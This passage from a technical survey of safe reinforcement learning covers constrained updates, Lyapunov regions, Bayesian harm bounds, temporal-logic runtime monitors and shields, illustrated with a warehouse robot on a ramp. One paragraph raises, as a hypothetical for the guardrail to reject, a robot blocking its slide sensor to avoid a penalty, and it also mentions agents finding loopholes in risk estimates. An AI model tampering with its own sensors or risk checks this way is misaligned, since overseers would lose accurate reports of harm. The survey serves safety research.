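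None of these formulas gives the cost of an action the agent has not tried. Mestres and colleagues note that common constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the agent meets its constraint *while it learns*. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds that many methods turn the limit on a whole trip into limits on single decisions. These methods need an estimate of the trip's cost and enforce the constraint poorly when that estimate is wrong.

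Mestres and colleagues try to keep the policy within its constraint throughout training. At each update, their algorithm chooses the change closest to the one that would improve the reward fastest, among changes that should preserve safety. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of rollouts. With a 1 percent limit on slides, a sampling error of one percentage point and a 5 percent chance of failure over 100 updates, their formula requires at least 176,000 trips per update.

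That is feasible only in simulation. They trained the policies there, where a slide harms no one, and then transferred them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The simulator is itself a form of prior knowledge.

### Enlarging a certified region

The designer of a physical robot often knows how to control it near some resting state. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from the region where this control works and enlarge it. Their main tool is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state $x$ a number $v(x)$ that is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, like height inside a bowl. If a policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state where $v(x) \le c$, a system that starts in one of these states stays among them and moves towards the goal. Control theorists call this set of states a region of attraction.

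The agent doesn't know the true dynamics, so it cannot calculate the next height exactly. It can calculate an upper bound from a Gaussian process, which supplies a predicted next state $\mu(x,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,a)$:

$$u(x,a) = v(\mu(x,a)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,a).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the confidence level and $L_v$ is the steepest slope of the bowl. The program certifies a region if $u(x,\pi(x)) < v(x)$ everywhere in it. (It can check only a grid of states, so the real condition includes a margin for the gaps between grid points.)

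For example, let $x$ be the robot's sideways drift on the ramp in centimetres and let $v$ be the size of the drift, so $L_v = 1$. At a drift of 10, the model predicts that steering will reduce it to 6, with an uncertainty $\beta\sigma$ of 3. The upper bound is 9, which is below 10, so the state passes. At a drift of 20, the model predicts 12 with an uncertainty of 9. The upper bound is 21, which is above 20, so the state fails even though the drift will probably shrink. If measurements at smaller drifts reduce the uncertainty to 7, the upper bound becomes 19 and the program can extend the region to 20 centimetres.

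The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest region of the bowl that passes the test under this policy.
3. Among the actions whose next state stays in the region even in the worst case, choose the one with the most uncertain result.
4. Drive to the chosen state with the current policy, take the action, and add the result to the data. If the exploration comes near the edge of the region, the current policy serves as the backup policy.

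*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) gave an earlier method for learning such a region by experiment while, with high probability, staying inside it. The later method of Berkenkamp and colleagues also changes the policy as it learns. They prove for an idealised version that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no measurement takes the system out of the true region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, this version also certifies at least as much as a reference method that knows the results of actions in its safe set to within a chosen accuracy.

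They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor of limited strength has to balance upright. The mass in the starting model was too low, and the model left out friction. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had enlarged the region and improved the control considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of $\beta$ too conservative and fixed it at 2 for the test. This gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together, so the $1-\delta$ guarantee doesn't cover the test. The grid also limits the method to systems with few dimensions, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

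The theory assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic, with noise only in the measurements, so it can't model the warehouse ramp, where a slide happens by chance on 5 percent of crossings. It also assumes a known limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change, which a sudden loss of grip may exceed. Both assumptions are more plausible for a drone or a robot arm moving freely through the air.

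### Improving on a policy that already works

Safe policy improvement uses a baseline policy with a known return, such as the corridor policy. In Delgrange's description, the method keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the baseline under all of them.

Forty crossings with two slides are too few to show which route is better, so the robot keeps to the corridor. Eight slides in 160 crossings would bring the upper end of the Wilson interval for the slide probability just below 0.1, and the ramp would then be better than the corridor under every plausible model. The method would accept the ramp, and the robot would slide on about one trip in twenty. In this literature, "safe" means that the return does not fall, so harm matters only to the extent that the designer has included it in the reward.

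Classical methods need plenty of data on every combination of state and action. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, drop this requirement and instead limit how far the policy may move in one update. For every action that the old policy $\pi$ can take, the new policy $\pi'$ must satisfy

$$2-C \le \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} \le C, \qquad 1<C<2.$$

This keeps the new policy mostly in situations the old one has visited, where the model has data. In a finite environment with exact calculations, repeated updates of this kind never lower the return, and the policy converges to the best one.

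When the agent plans in a learned model, the real improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus an error term

$$\zeta = T\,\ell\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the average length of an episode, $\ell$ combines the model's average errors in rewards and transitions, and $D$ is the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. The theorem requires $D$ to stay below $1/\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ an update may multiply an action's probability by no more than 1.01. A robot that takes the ramp on one trip in a hundred would need nearly 400 updates to reach one trip in two. With $T = 10$ and $D = 1.005$, the error term is about 3,000 times $\ell$, so even an $\ell$ of 0.001 allows an error of 3 points. That is nearly as large as the ramp's advantage over the corridor, which is 3.5 points if the ramp causes a slide on one crossing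 in twenty.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages large policy changes instead of forbidding them. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that also limits policy changes, and adds penalties for model errors.

Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI in a maze with two similar branches, which the agent saw as raw pixels. At the end of one branch, moving up earned a large reward. At the end of the other, which the agent rarely reached, the same move brought a large penalty. PPO learned an internal representation that did not distinguish the two end cells, so its best option was to avoid the move in both. It scored about 4.8 points, while DeepSPI, which distinguished the cells, scored about 8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI also scored higher overall than PPO and an earlier model-based method.

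These experiments measured scores and did not count harmful events. The main algorithm uses its world model to improve the agent's internal codes, not to plan. A variant that trained its policy on imagined trajectories made progress in several games, but Delgrange later wrote that a practical algorithm that acts through its world model was still missing.

Under the condition on the ratio, an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so a robot that initially uses only the corridor will never try the ramp. Giving the ramp even a small probability exposes the robot to the risk from the start.

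### Bounding harm when several theories fit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses how a checking program can limit the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. The program starts with a list of theories, each of which predicts how likely harm is after a given action. Each theory $i$ has a prior probability $P(i)$, and as data $Z$ arrive, Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability $P(i\mid Z)$.

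The average of the theories' predictions can be far too low if the true theory, $i^*$, currently has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore first bound how small that weight can get. Let $W = 1/P(i^*\mid Z)$, where $Z$ is the data so far. They prove that the expected value of $W$ never rises as data come in. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $W$ *ever* grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$.

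The weak bound follows almost at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all actions,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*) \le \max_i \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The maximum includes a term for the true theory $i^*$. That term is at least $P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)$ as long as the posterior of $i^*$ is at least $\delta P(i^*)$.

The tighter bound comes from discarding theories instead of dividing by a small number. The program ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound is then the highest harm probability that any remaining theory predicts.

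Suppose there are two theories of the ramp, with slide probabilities of 1 percent and 8 percent, each with a prior of one half. With $\delta = 0.05$, the product $\delta P(i^*)$ is 0.025, so $\alpha$ can be 0.024. If all the crossings so far have been clean, the figures are as follows:

| Clean crossings | Posterior of the 8% theory | Average prediction | Weak bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
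| 0 | 50% | 4.5% | 160% | 8% |
| 20 | 19% | 2.3% | 60% | 8% |
| 51 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 39% | 1% |

The weak bound starts above 100 percent, so it carries no information. In this example it cannot fall below about 36 percent, however much data the robot collects. If the designer allows at most a 2 percent risk, a program that uses this bound will never let the robot use the ramp. The tighter bound stays at 8 percent until the 51st clean crossing, when the program discards the 8 percent theory and the bound drops to 1 percent.

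A program that uses the average prediction would permit the ramp after 25 clean crossings. If the true slide probability is 8 percent, the chance that the first 25 crossings are all clean is about 12 percent, and the chance that the first 51 are all clean is 1.4 percent.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The program finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm prediction as the bound. The bound is correct from some point onwards, but the proof does not establish when. In the ramp example, the rule switches to the 1 percent theory after 29 clean crossings in a row, which would happen about 9 percent of the time even if the true probability of harm were 8 percent. The assumption about the data is also doubtful for a learning agent, because its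 observations change as its policy changes.

Bengio and colleagues built a game with ten actions, whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with staying safe. They compared guardrails over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. One guardrail used the average prediction, another used the true theory, and others used the bounds.

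With $\alpha$ close to 0, the tighter bound led to few explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the tighter bound performed much like the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But for the theorem to give 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, because there are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal priors.

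Even the guardrail that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 percent risk per action. Taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives about a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't keep the risk low over a whole run. A robot that takes a 1 percent risk on every trip will probably have an accident within 70 trips.

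### When the true theory is missing

All of these bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

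On the ramp, the failure would be harder to notice. Suppose the true slide probability is 3 percent and the list still contains only 1 percent and 8 percent. Each slide multiplies the odds in favour of the 8 percent theory by 8, and each clean crossing multiplies them by about 0.93. At a true rate of 3 percent, the clean crossings outweigh the slides in the long run. After about 420 crossings on average, the program discards the 8 percent theory and sets the bound at 1 percent. It then permits the ramp under the 2 percent limit, although the true risk is 3 percent. More data only raise the probability it assigns to the 1 percent theory.

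With independent data, the posterior generally concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The closest theory may well underestimate the danger of some actions.

The designer can add more theories, but the bound becomes more pessimistic. With a hundred theories of equal prior probability, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005 instead of 0.025, so the program takes much longer to discard alarming theories. No list of slide probabilities helps with an outcome nobody thought of, such as the rack of solvent.

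Some theories also make the same predictions about everything the agent can observe. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal shows when harm *occurs* with the theory that it shows when harm is *recorded*. As long as the recording works, no data can distinguish them. If the robot could avoid a penalty by blocking its slide sensor, the two theories' predictions would differ only once it had done so. With a small enough $\alpha$, the tighter bound very probably keeps both theories on the list, so the program can treat tampering with the sensor as a possible harm and reject it.

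Exact posteriors are easy to calculate for 1,024 lists of digits but not for theories of a whole warehouse, so a real system would have to approximate them, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for that network's errors and how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### The price of caution

Under a 2 percent limit, the tighter bound rules out the ramp on the robot's first trip, so the robot never collects the data that could change the decision. If the slide probability is really 1 percent, the ramp is worth 16.3 points, and the robot gives up 6.3 points on every trip. The 51 clean crossings in the table have to come from a source other than the robot's own trips.

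Berkenkamp and colleagues reduce this problem where the dynamics are smooth, because the agent can learn something about nearby states from data collected in safe ones. A robot could start at walking pace and increase its speed gradually. The agent still can't reach a good region if every path there passes through states that the method can't certify as safe.

The most direct approach is for the agent to ask for help. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit how much an overcautious guardrail restricts the agent, but they did not test this and leave it as an open problem.

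In the warehouse, a supervisor could clear the work area before letting the robot cross. If each supervised crossing earns 5 points less than a corridor trip, 51 of them reduce the total by 255 points. On a ramp with a slide probability of 1 percent, the robot would recover those points in about 41 trips. If the ramp turns out to be worse, the robot loses only the points given up during the supervised crossings, and nobody gets hurt.

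This works only if the supervised crossings resemble the later ones. If the supervisor is free only on dry days, 51 clean crossings provide little evidence about the ramp when it is wet.

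## Monitors that check safety rules during operation

A supervisor watching the ramp needs a way to tell the robot when people are in the work area. Suppose a warning light flashes once when someone walks in, and a radio signal gives the all-clear when the area is empty again. The site rule is: "After a warning light, do not enter the work area until it clears." The designer has to translate that sentence into a form a program can execute.

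### From a sentence to an automaton

The designer first picks basic statements that are true or false at each step. Let $w$ mean that the light flashes, $c$ that the all-clear arrives, and $e$ that the robot crosses the line into the work area. These choices settle questions that the sentence leaves open. For example, a robot that is already inside when the light flashes doesn't break the rule, but it would break it immediately if $e$ meant being inside.

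Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins such statements with operators about time. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ that it holds now or at some later step. The "weak until", $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$, means that $p$ holds at every step before $q$ first does, or forever if $q$ never does. The rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(w \rightarrow (\neg e \;\mathbf{W}\; c)\big).$$

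Whenever the light flashes, the robot stays out from that step until the all-clear. LTL's ordinary "until" would also require the all-clear to come eventually, which the robot cannot control.

A finite automaton can check this formula. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them according to what happens at each step. Three states are enough here:

- *Free*: no warning is pending. A flash leads to Warned, or straight to Violated if the robot enters at the same step. (A flash with a simultaneous all-clear changes nothing.)
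- *Warned*: a warning is pending. The all-clear leads back to Free, and an entry without it leads to Violated.
- *Violated*: the automaton stays here whatever happens next.

A record of events that ends in Violated is a violating prefix, because no continuation can repair it. A short run looks like this:

| Step | What happens | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Free | Inconclusive |
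| 2 | The light flashes | Warned | Inconclusive |
| 3 | The robot waits | Warned | Inconclusive |
| 4 | The all-clear arrives | Free | Inconclusive |
| 5 | The robot enters | Free | Inconclusive |
| 6 | The robot leaves and the light flashes | Warned | Inconclusive |
| 7 | The robot enters | Violated | Violated |

The robot does the same thing at steps 5 and 7, and the two steps differ only in what the automaton has stored about earlier steps. If the light stayed on for as long as anyone was in the area, the rule would simplify to $\mathbf{G}(w \rightarrow \neg e)$ and the monitor would need no memory of earlier steps.

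Software can build such automata from formulas. It first constructs an automaton for the infinite runs that satisfy the formula, then marks every state from which no continuation can satisfy it. A finite record violates the rule once all the states it could have led to are marked. In the worst case, the finished monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but short rules usually give small automata. Each check is a single table lookup, however long the robot has been running.

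### What a finite record can settle

The verdict is "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation obeys it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Like the simpler work-area rule, the warning rule can never reach "satisfied", no matter how long the record goes without a violation. The verdict for "the robot eventually makes a delivery", $\mathbf{F}\,d$, becomes "satisfied" at the first delivery and can never be "violated", because a delivery could still follow any finite wait.

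Some properties can be neither confirmed nor refuted by observing a finite run. One example is "every warning is eventually followed by an all-clear", or $\mathbf{G}(w \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,c)$. An hour without an all-clear doesn't refute it, since the signal may still come, and an all-clear doesn't confirm it, since another warning may follow. A monitor for this property would report "inconclusive" forever. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. Requiring the all-clear within 100 steps turns the property into a safety property, and the monitor can then detect a violation when the deadline is missed.

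*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, presents WiseML, a 2019 framework that surrounds a learning agent with monitors for four kinds of rules: something never happens, something always holds, one thing comes before another, or one thing eventually follows another. For "eventually follows" rules, the program requires the response at the next step, the shortest possible deadline. This is stricter than the formula, and it is fair only because the agent in their test world can always respond immediately.

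That world is a grid with a door, a light switch and water tiles that kill the agent. Mallozzi and colleagues generated 150 grids at random and trained agents ten times on each, with and without the monitors. In the training runs that converged, agents without monitors died between about 2,700 and 8,300 times per run on average, depending on the size of the grid. Agents with monitors never died. They also learned more reliably. On the largest grids, 66 percent of their runs converged, against 2 percent without monitors. Some of that advantage probably came from the rules, because two of the five made the agent switch on lights and open doors, which it has to do to reach its goal. The monitors also changed the agent's rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much blocking alone contributed.

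The monitors can prevent all deaths in the grid because they receive perfect information about the agent's surroundings and a step towards water always ends in the water. The program can therefore reject a bad step without estimating probabilities. Taking the ramp usually ends well for the warehouse robot, so its monitor has to estimate the probability of a violation.

### The chance of a violation within the next few steps

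For this, the monitor needs the agent's model as well as the automaton. The standard method runs them side by side as a combined system called their product. Each state $(s,q)$ of the product consists of a model state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. When the model moves to $s'$, the automaton reads the set $L(s')$ of basic statements that are true in $s'$ and moves to $\delta(q,L(s'))$. The number of product states is at most the number of model states times the number of automaton states.

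Let $V_n(s,q)$ be the probability of reaching Violated within $n$ steps under the policy $\pi$. It is 1 if $q$ is already Violated. Otherwise $V_0(s,q)=0$, and

$$V_n(s,q)=\sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\;V_{n-1}\big(s',\delta(q,L(s'))\big).$$

If the monitor doesn't know the policy, it can use the action with the largest sum at each step, which gives the worst case.

A designer can state the bounded probabilistic property that, with probability at least $1-\Delta$, no violation occurs in the next $n$ steps. This property holds exactly when $V_n(s,q) \le \Delta$. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) define risk as the probability of a violation within a given horizon. Their monitors raise an alarm when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

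Suppose the robot is at the top of the ramp, three steps from the bottom. Only the last step can take it into the work area, with a slide probability of 0.05. At each step, a pending warning clears with probability 0.2, and if none is pending, the light flashes with probability 0.1. The calculation starts at the bottom. With one step left and a warning pending, a violation requires a slide and no all-clear, which has probability $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. With no warning pending, it requires a flash and a slide at the same step, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. With two steps left and a warning pending, the risk is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.005 = 0.033$, and so on:

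| Steps left | Risk with a warning pending | Risk with none pending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.85% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.1% |

For $\Delta = 0.02$, the property holds at the top of the ramp if no warning is pending and fails if one is.

The table treats the slide probability as exact, but after two slides in forty crossings its Wilson interval ran from 0.009 to 0.18. The risk at the top is proportional to the slide probability, so it lies between 0.5 and 10 percent with a warning pending and between 0.2 and 3.9 percent without one. A monitor that uses the upper ends of these ranges would raise an alarm in both cases.

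### When sensors hide the state

So far the monitor has had accurate information about where the robot is and whether the light has flashed, but a real camera can miss a flash. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) lists uncertainty in the sensors, the environment and the data.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's camera reports the vehicle's position with errors, so the monitor keeps a belief (a probability for each possible true state) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reading.

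In their example, the vehicle starts on the right of the runway and moves to the middle with probability 1/2. The camera then reports "middle", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The two possibilities have weights $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$ and $1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/6$, so the vehicle is in the middle with probability 9/13, or 69 percent. To estimate the overall risk, the monitor averages the risks in the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If the risk of a crash were 20 percent with the vehicle in the middle and 1 percent with it on the right, the estimate would be about 14 percent.

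The problem becomes much harder if nobody knows how likely the driver is to cross. The monitor then has to calculate the risk for the worst behaviour that fits the readings, and keep a separate belief for each way the driver might have acted. Junges and colleagues construct systems with $2n+1$ states in which the monitor needs $2^n$ beliefs, which is more than a million for 41 states. They also prove that discarding beliefs, even ones that look harmless now, can make the monitor underestimate the risk later. Rounding small probabilities to zero is no safer. In one of their examples, a monitor rounds a probability of 1/4 down to zero, and the next observation then appears impossible.

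Their alternative avoids storing beliefs. The program makes one copy of the model for each observation in the record and sends any path that doesn't match an observation back to the start. It then calculates the highest probability, over all behaviours of the driver, that the remaining paths end in a violation. Linear programming solves this in polynomial time. But the memory required grows with the record, so a robot that runs all day would have to discard old observations somehow.

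### Learning the monitor's model

Junges and colleagues assume that the model is already available, while Skurka and colleagues learn it from simulated runs. They use a hidden Markov model, which gives the probabilities of moving between states and of each sensor reading in each state, but they replace the transition probabilities with intervals. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those intervals.

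The learning program starts with very wide intervals and a weight $m$ that gives the number of observations the starting interval counts for. If a transition occurs $k$ times in $N$ trials, each end $I$ of its interval becomes

$$\frac{m\,I+k}{m+N}.$$

When new data conflict with the current intervals, the program uses a smaller weight, so the intervals adapt faster. Suppose the slide probability starts at $[0.01, 0.99]$ with a weight of 1. Two slides in forty crossings change the interval to $[0.049, 0.073]$, which is much narrower than the Wilson interval. If the true slide probability were 0.1, which is well outside the new interval, two or fewer slides in forty crossings would still occur about 22 percent of the time.

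Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model lies within the intervals, their monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor, which uses the true model but receives only the sensor readings. For the learned intervals, they prove only that the endpoints converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit. With finite data, the true model may lie outside the intervals, and the monitor may then underestimate the risk.

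The intervals narrow quickly for frequently visited states but stay wide for rare ones. The program therefore tests the monitor on sample records and calculates the lowest and highest risk for each. Where the gap between them is large, it runs more simulations from states that the record could have led to. It stops when the average gap falls below a chosen limit. The simulator must be able to start in any state, including dangerous ones, and the designer must know in advance which states and transitions are possible.

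Skurka and colleagues tested the method on versions of the landing problem, on a task in which one robot observes another's position and must avoid a collision, and on snakes and ladders. The models had between 101 and 21,520 states, and the monitors looked 5 to 35 steps ahead. Two of the baselines, a regression model and a neural network with conformal prediction, predicted risk directly from the sensor readings. A third was a hidden Markov model with single probabilities instead of intervals.

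At every alarm threshold, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor in all but one of the benchmarks for which Skurka and colleagues draw firm conclusions. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner did not receive all the relevant variables. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The regression and neural monitors were much less accurate, but this comparison somewhat favours the interval method because it received the list of states and transitions and because, as Skurka and colleagues note, the neural method was designed for systems without random dynamics.

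The comparison with the monitor that used single probabilities is more informative, because both monitors used the same kind of model. On one version of the collision task, the single-probability monitor underestimated the risk for almost half the records, though mostly by small amounts. In a benchmark built to contain rarely visited regions, some of its underestimates were large, and it rated dangerous situations as fairly safe. The interval monitor overestimated the risk there, because its intervals were still wide.

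The targeted simulations helped on some tasks and made little difference on others. At best, they cut the exploration needed to learn an equally good monitor by about a third. Model size also limited the method. The run on the model with 21,520 states did not finish within twelve hours, and on one with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's.

### Prediction from the agent's own values

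A monitor can also work without a model of the world. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts violations from the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the return for each action. It doesn't need the camera images or the agent's internal structure.

The program divides each Q-value by a chosen width $d$ and rounds up. It treats two states as the same if the results agree for every action. With $d = 5$, a state where the ramp is worth 13.5 and the corridor 10 gives the pair (3, 2), and so does a state with values 12 and 9. The program records each trial run as a list of zeros and ones showing which groups of states the agent visited. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. At every step during operation, the forest estimates the probability of a violation from the groups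 visited so far.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and driving on a highway. They report that the monitor predicted violations accurately and with few false alarms, about halfway through a run and before the violation occurred. The highway training data contained 4,000 runs, 222 of which ended in a collision. Such a monitor learns from examples of the harm it should predict, so its developers need a simulator or a history of accidents.

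Its description of a run also leaves out the order of events, which matters for the warning rule because entry is allowed only after the all-clear. If two runs visit the same groups in a different order, the forest receives identical lists and gives both runs the same probability. It also can't separate situations that the agent values equally. If the robot has never learned that a wet ramp is worse than a dry one, both may fall into the same group. When the agent reached a state whose group was missing from the training data, Zolfagharian and colleagues could either stop the agent or ignore the state. They ignored such states because they were rare in the tests and the predictions were still correct. Ignoring them is the less cautious choice for an agent that does not know what its actions will do.

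### Missed violations, false alarms and time

Every predictive monitor needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more violations but produces more false alarms. SMARLA calculates an interval around the average of its trees' predictions, and can be set to raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval, the average, or the lower end reaches the threshold. For example, if 100 trees give an average of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 percent interval is 0.39 to 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, only the upper-end setting would trigger an alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the upper-end setting for their tests.

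However, the interval's width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ here is the number of trees. With 10,000 trees and the same average and standard deviation, the upper end would be 0.456, and the alarm would not go off. The designer would have learned nothing new about the danger, so the interval is a poor measure of ignorance.

When violations are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. A monitor might detect 95 percent of unsafe trips and wrongly raise an alarm on 5 percent of safe ones. About half of its alarms are correct if one trip in 20 is unsafe, but fewer than 2 percent are correct if one trip in 1,000 is unsafe. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 2 percent, most of its alarms will come in situations that would not have led to a violation, even if its risk estimates are perfect. At a 3 percent risk, for example, 97 out of 100 situations would not lead to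 one. Operators who judge the monitor by outcomes may be tempted to switch it off.

The monitor also has to finish its check before the robot acts. On a version of the collision task with 2,161 states, Skurka and colleagues' interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per check. A check took 1.8 milliseconds with single probabilities, 1.6 with the neural method on a graphics processor and 0.003 with regression. Skurka and colleagues had not optimised their program for speed. A robot that decides ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per decision, so checking five possible actions with the interval monitor would use all of its time. If the monitor can observe the true state, the designer can calculate all the risks in advance and store them in a table, but the table goes out of date whenever the learned model or the policy changes.

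An early alarm leaves more time for whatever replaces the rejected action. In the ramp example, the risk at the top is 2.8 percent, so a limit of 3 percent would let the robot start down with a warning pending. If no all-clear arrives, the risk rises to 3.3 percent one step later, and the alarm goes off when the robot is already on the ramp.

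## Shields that replace unsafe actions

If the alarm goes off when the robot is already on the ramp, braking may no longer help. A shield therefore has to reject an action while a safe alternative is still available. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They build the shield from a given model, so they can work out in advance the last moment when it can still prevent harm.

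### The last safe moment

Suppose the robot drives straight towards the line around the work area. Its state consists of its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells before the line. At each step it can slow down by 1, keep its speed or speed up by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. The program starts with every state in which the robot has not crossed the line. It then repeatedly removes the states from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state:

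- Round 1 removes speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with one free cell or none. From there, even braking takes the robot over the line.
- Round 2 removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leaves the robot right at the line at speed 2, a state that the program has already removed.
- Round 3 removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is one of the remaining states. If the robot is at speed 2 with three free cells ahead, speeding up would take it to the line but not over it. The shield still rejects this action because the robot would then be at speed 3 with no room to brake, but it permits the robot to keep its speed.

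Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to remaining states, so the robot never crosses the line. The shield rejects only actions that could make a crossing unavoidable. For a rule that depends on earlier events, such as the warning-light rule, the program does the same calculation on pairs of model state and automaton state. It can then give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it.

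### Allowing a little risk

This calculation ignores probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, and may therefore block most actions. Like a constraint that must hold with probability 1, such a shield would never permit the ramp.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible, and let $V(s)$ be the lowest such probability in that state. The shield permits the action if

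$$\delta\, Q(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.2$, an action may be up to five times as risky as the safest one.

A relative limit can give odd results. If the corridor has no risk, $V(s)$ is zero and the shield blocks the ramp for any $\delta$ above zero. If the safest action has a 20 percent risk, the shield permits an action that is certain to end in a violation.

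The limit also applies to each action separately. If the robot passes ten junctions, each with a ramp at 1 percent risk and a safest route at 0.2 percent, a shield with $\delta = 0.2$ permits all ten ramps. Taking every ramp gives a total risk of 9.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for the safest routes. Heck and colleagues note that such shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk and that $\delta$ is hard to tune.

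They also prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a given limit and also leave alone every policy that already complies. Their proof uses a small example, which can be adapted to the warehouse. A dispatcher sends the robot to the north or the south entrance with equal probability. Each entrance has a safe corridor and a ramp with a slide probability of 5 percent, and the limit on the total risk is 2.5 percent. A robot that takes the ramp at only one of the entrances complies, but a robot that takes whichever ramp it comes to has a risk of 5 percent. At the north entrance, the shield cannot tell what the robot would have done at the south entrance. If it permits both ramps, some robots will exceed the limit, and if it blocks one, it interferes with a robot that complied.

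A shield therefore needs an assumption about the situations that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in those situations, and an optimistic shield, which assumes that it behaves as safely as possible. In the warehouse, the pessimistic shield blocks both ramps and the optimistic shield permits both. Heck and colleagues report that pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones in their experiments, while optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

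Another option is a saturated shield, which is safe and cannot permit any further policy without breaking the limit. For the warehouse robot, it could permit the north ramp and block the south one, or the reverse. No algorithm computes such a shield directly, so Heck and colleagues build it up from recorded histories and the actions that followed them. The shield is safe at every stage and gradually permits more. They found it significantly more permissive than the alternatives, but it can require very many recorded histories. It also requires the exact transition probabilities, which the robot does not have.

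### Simulating instead of solving

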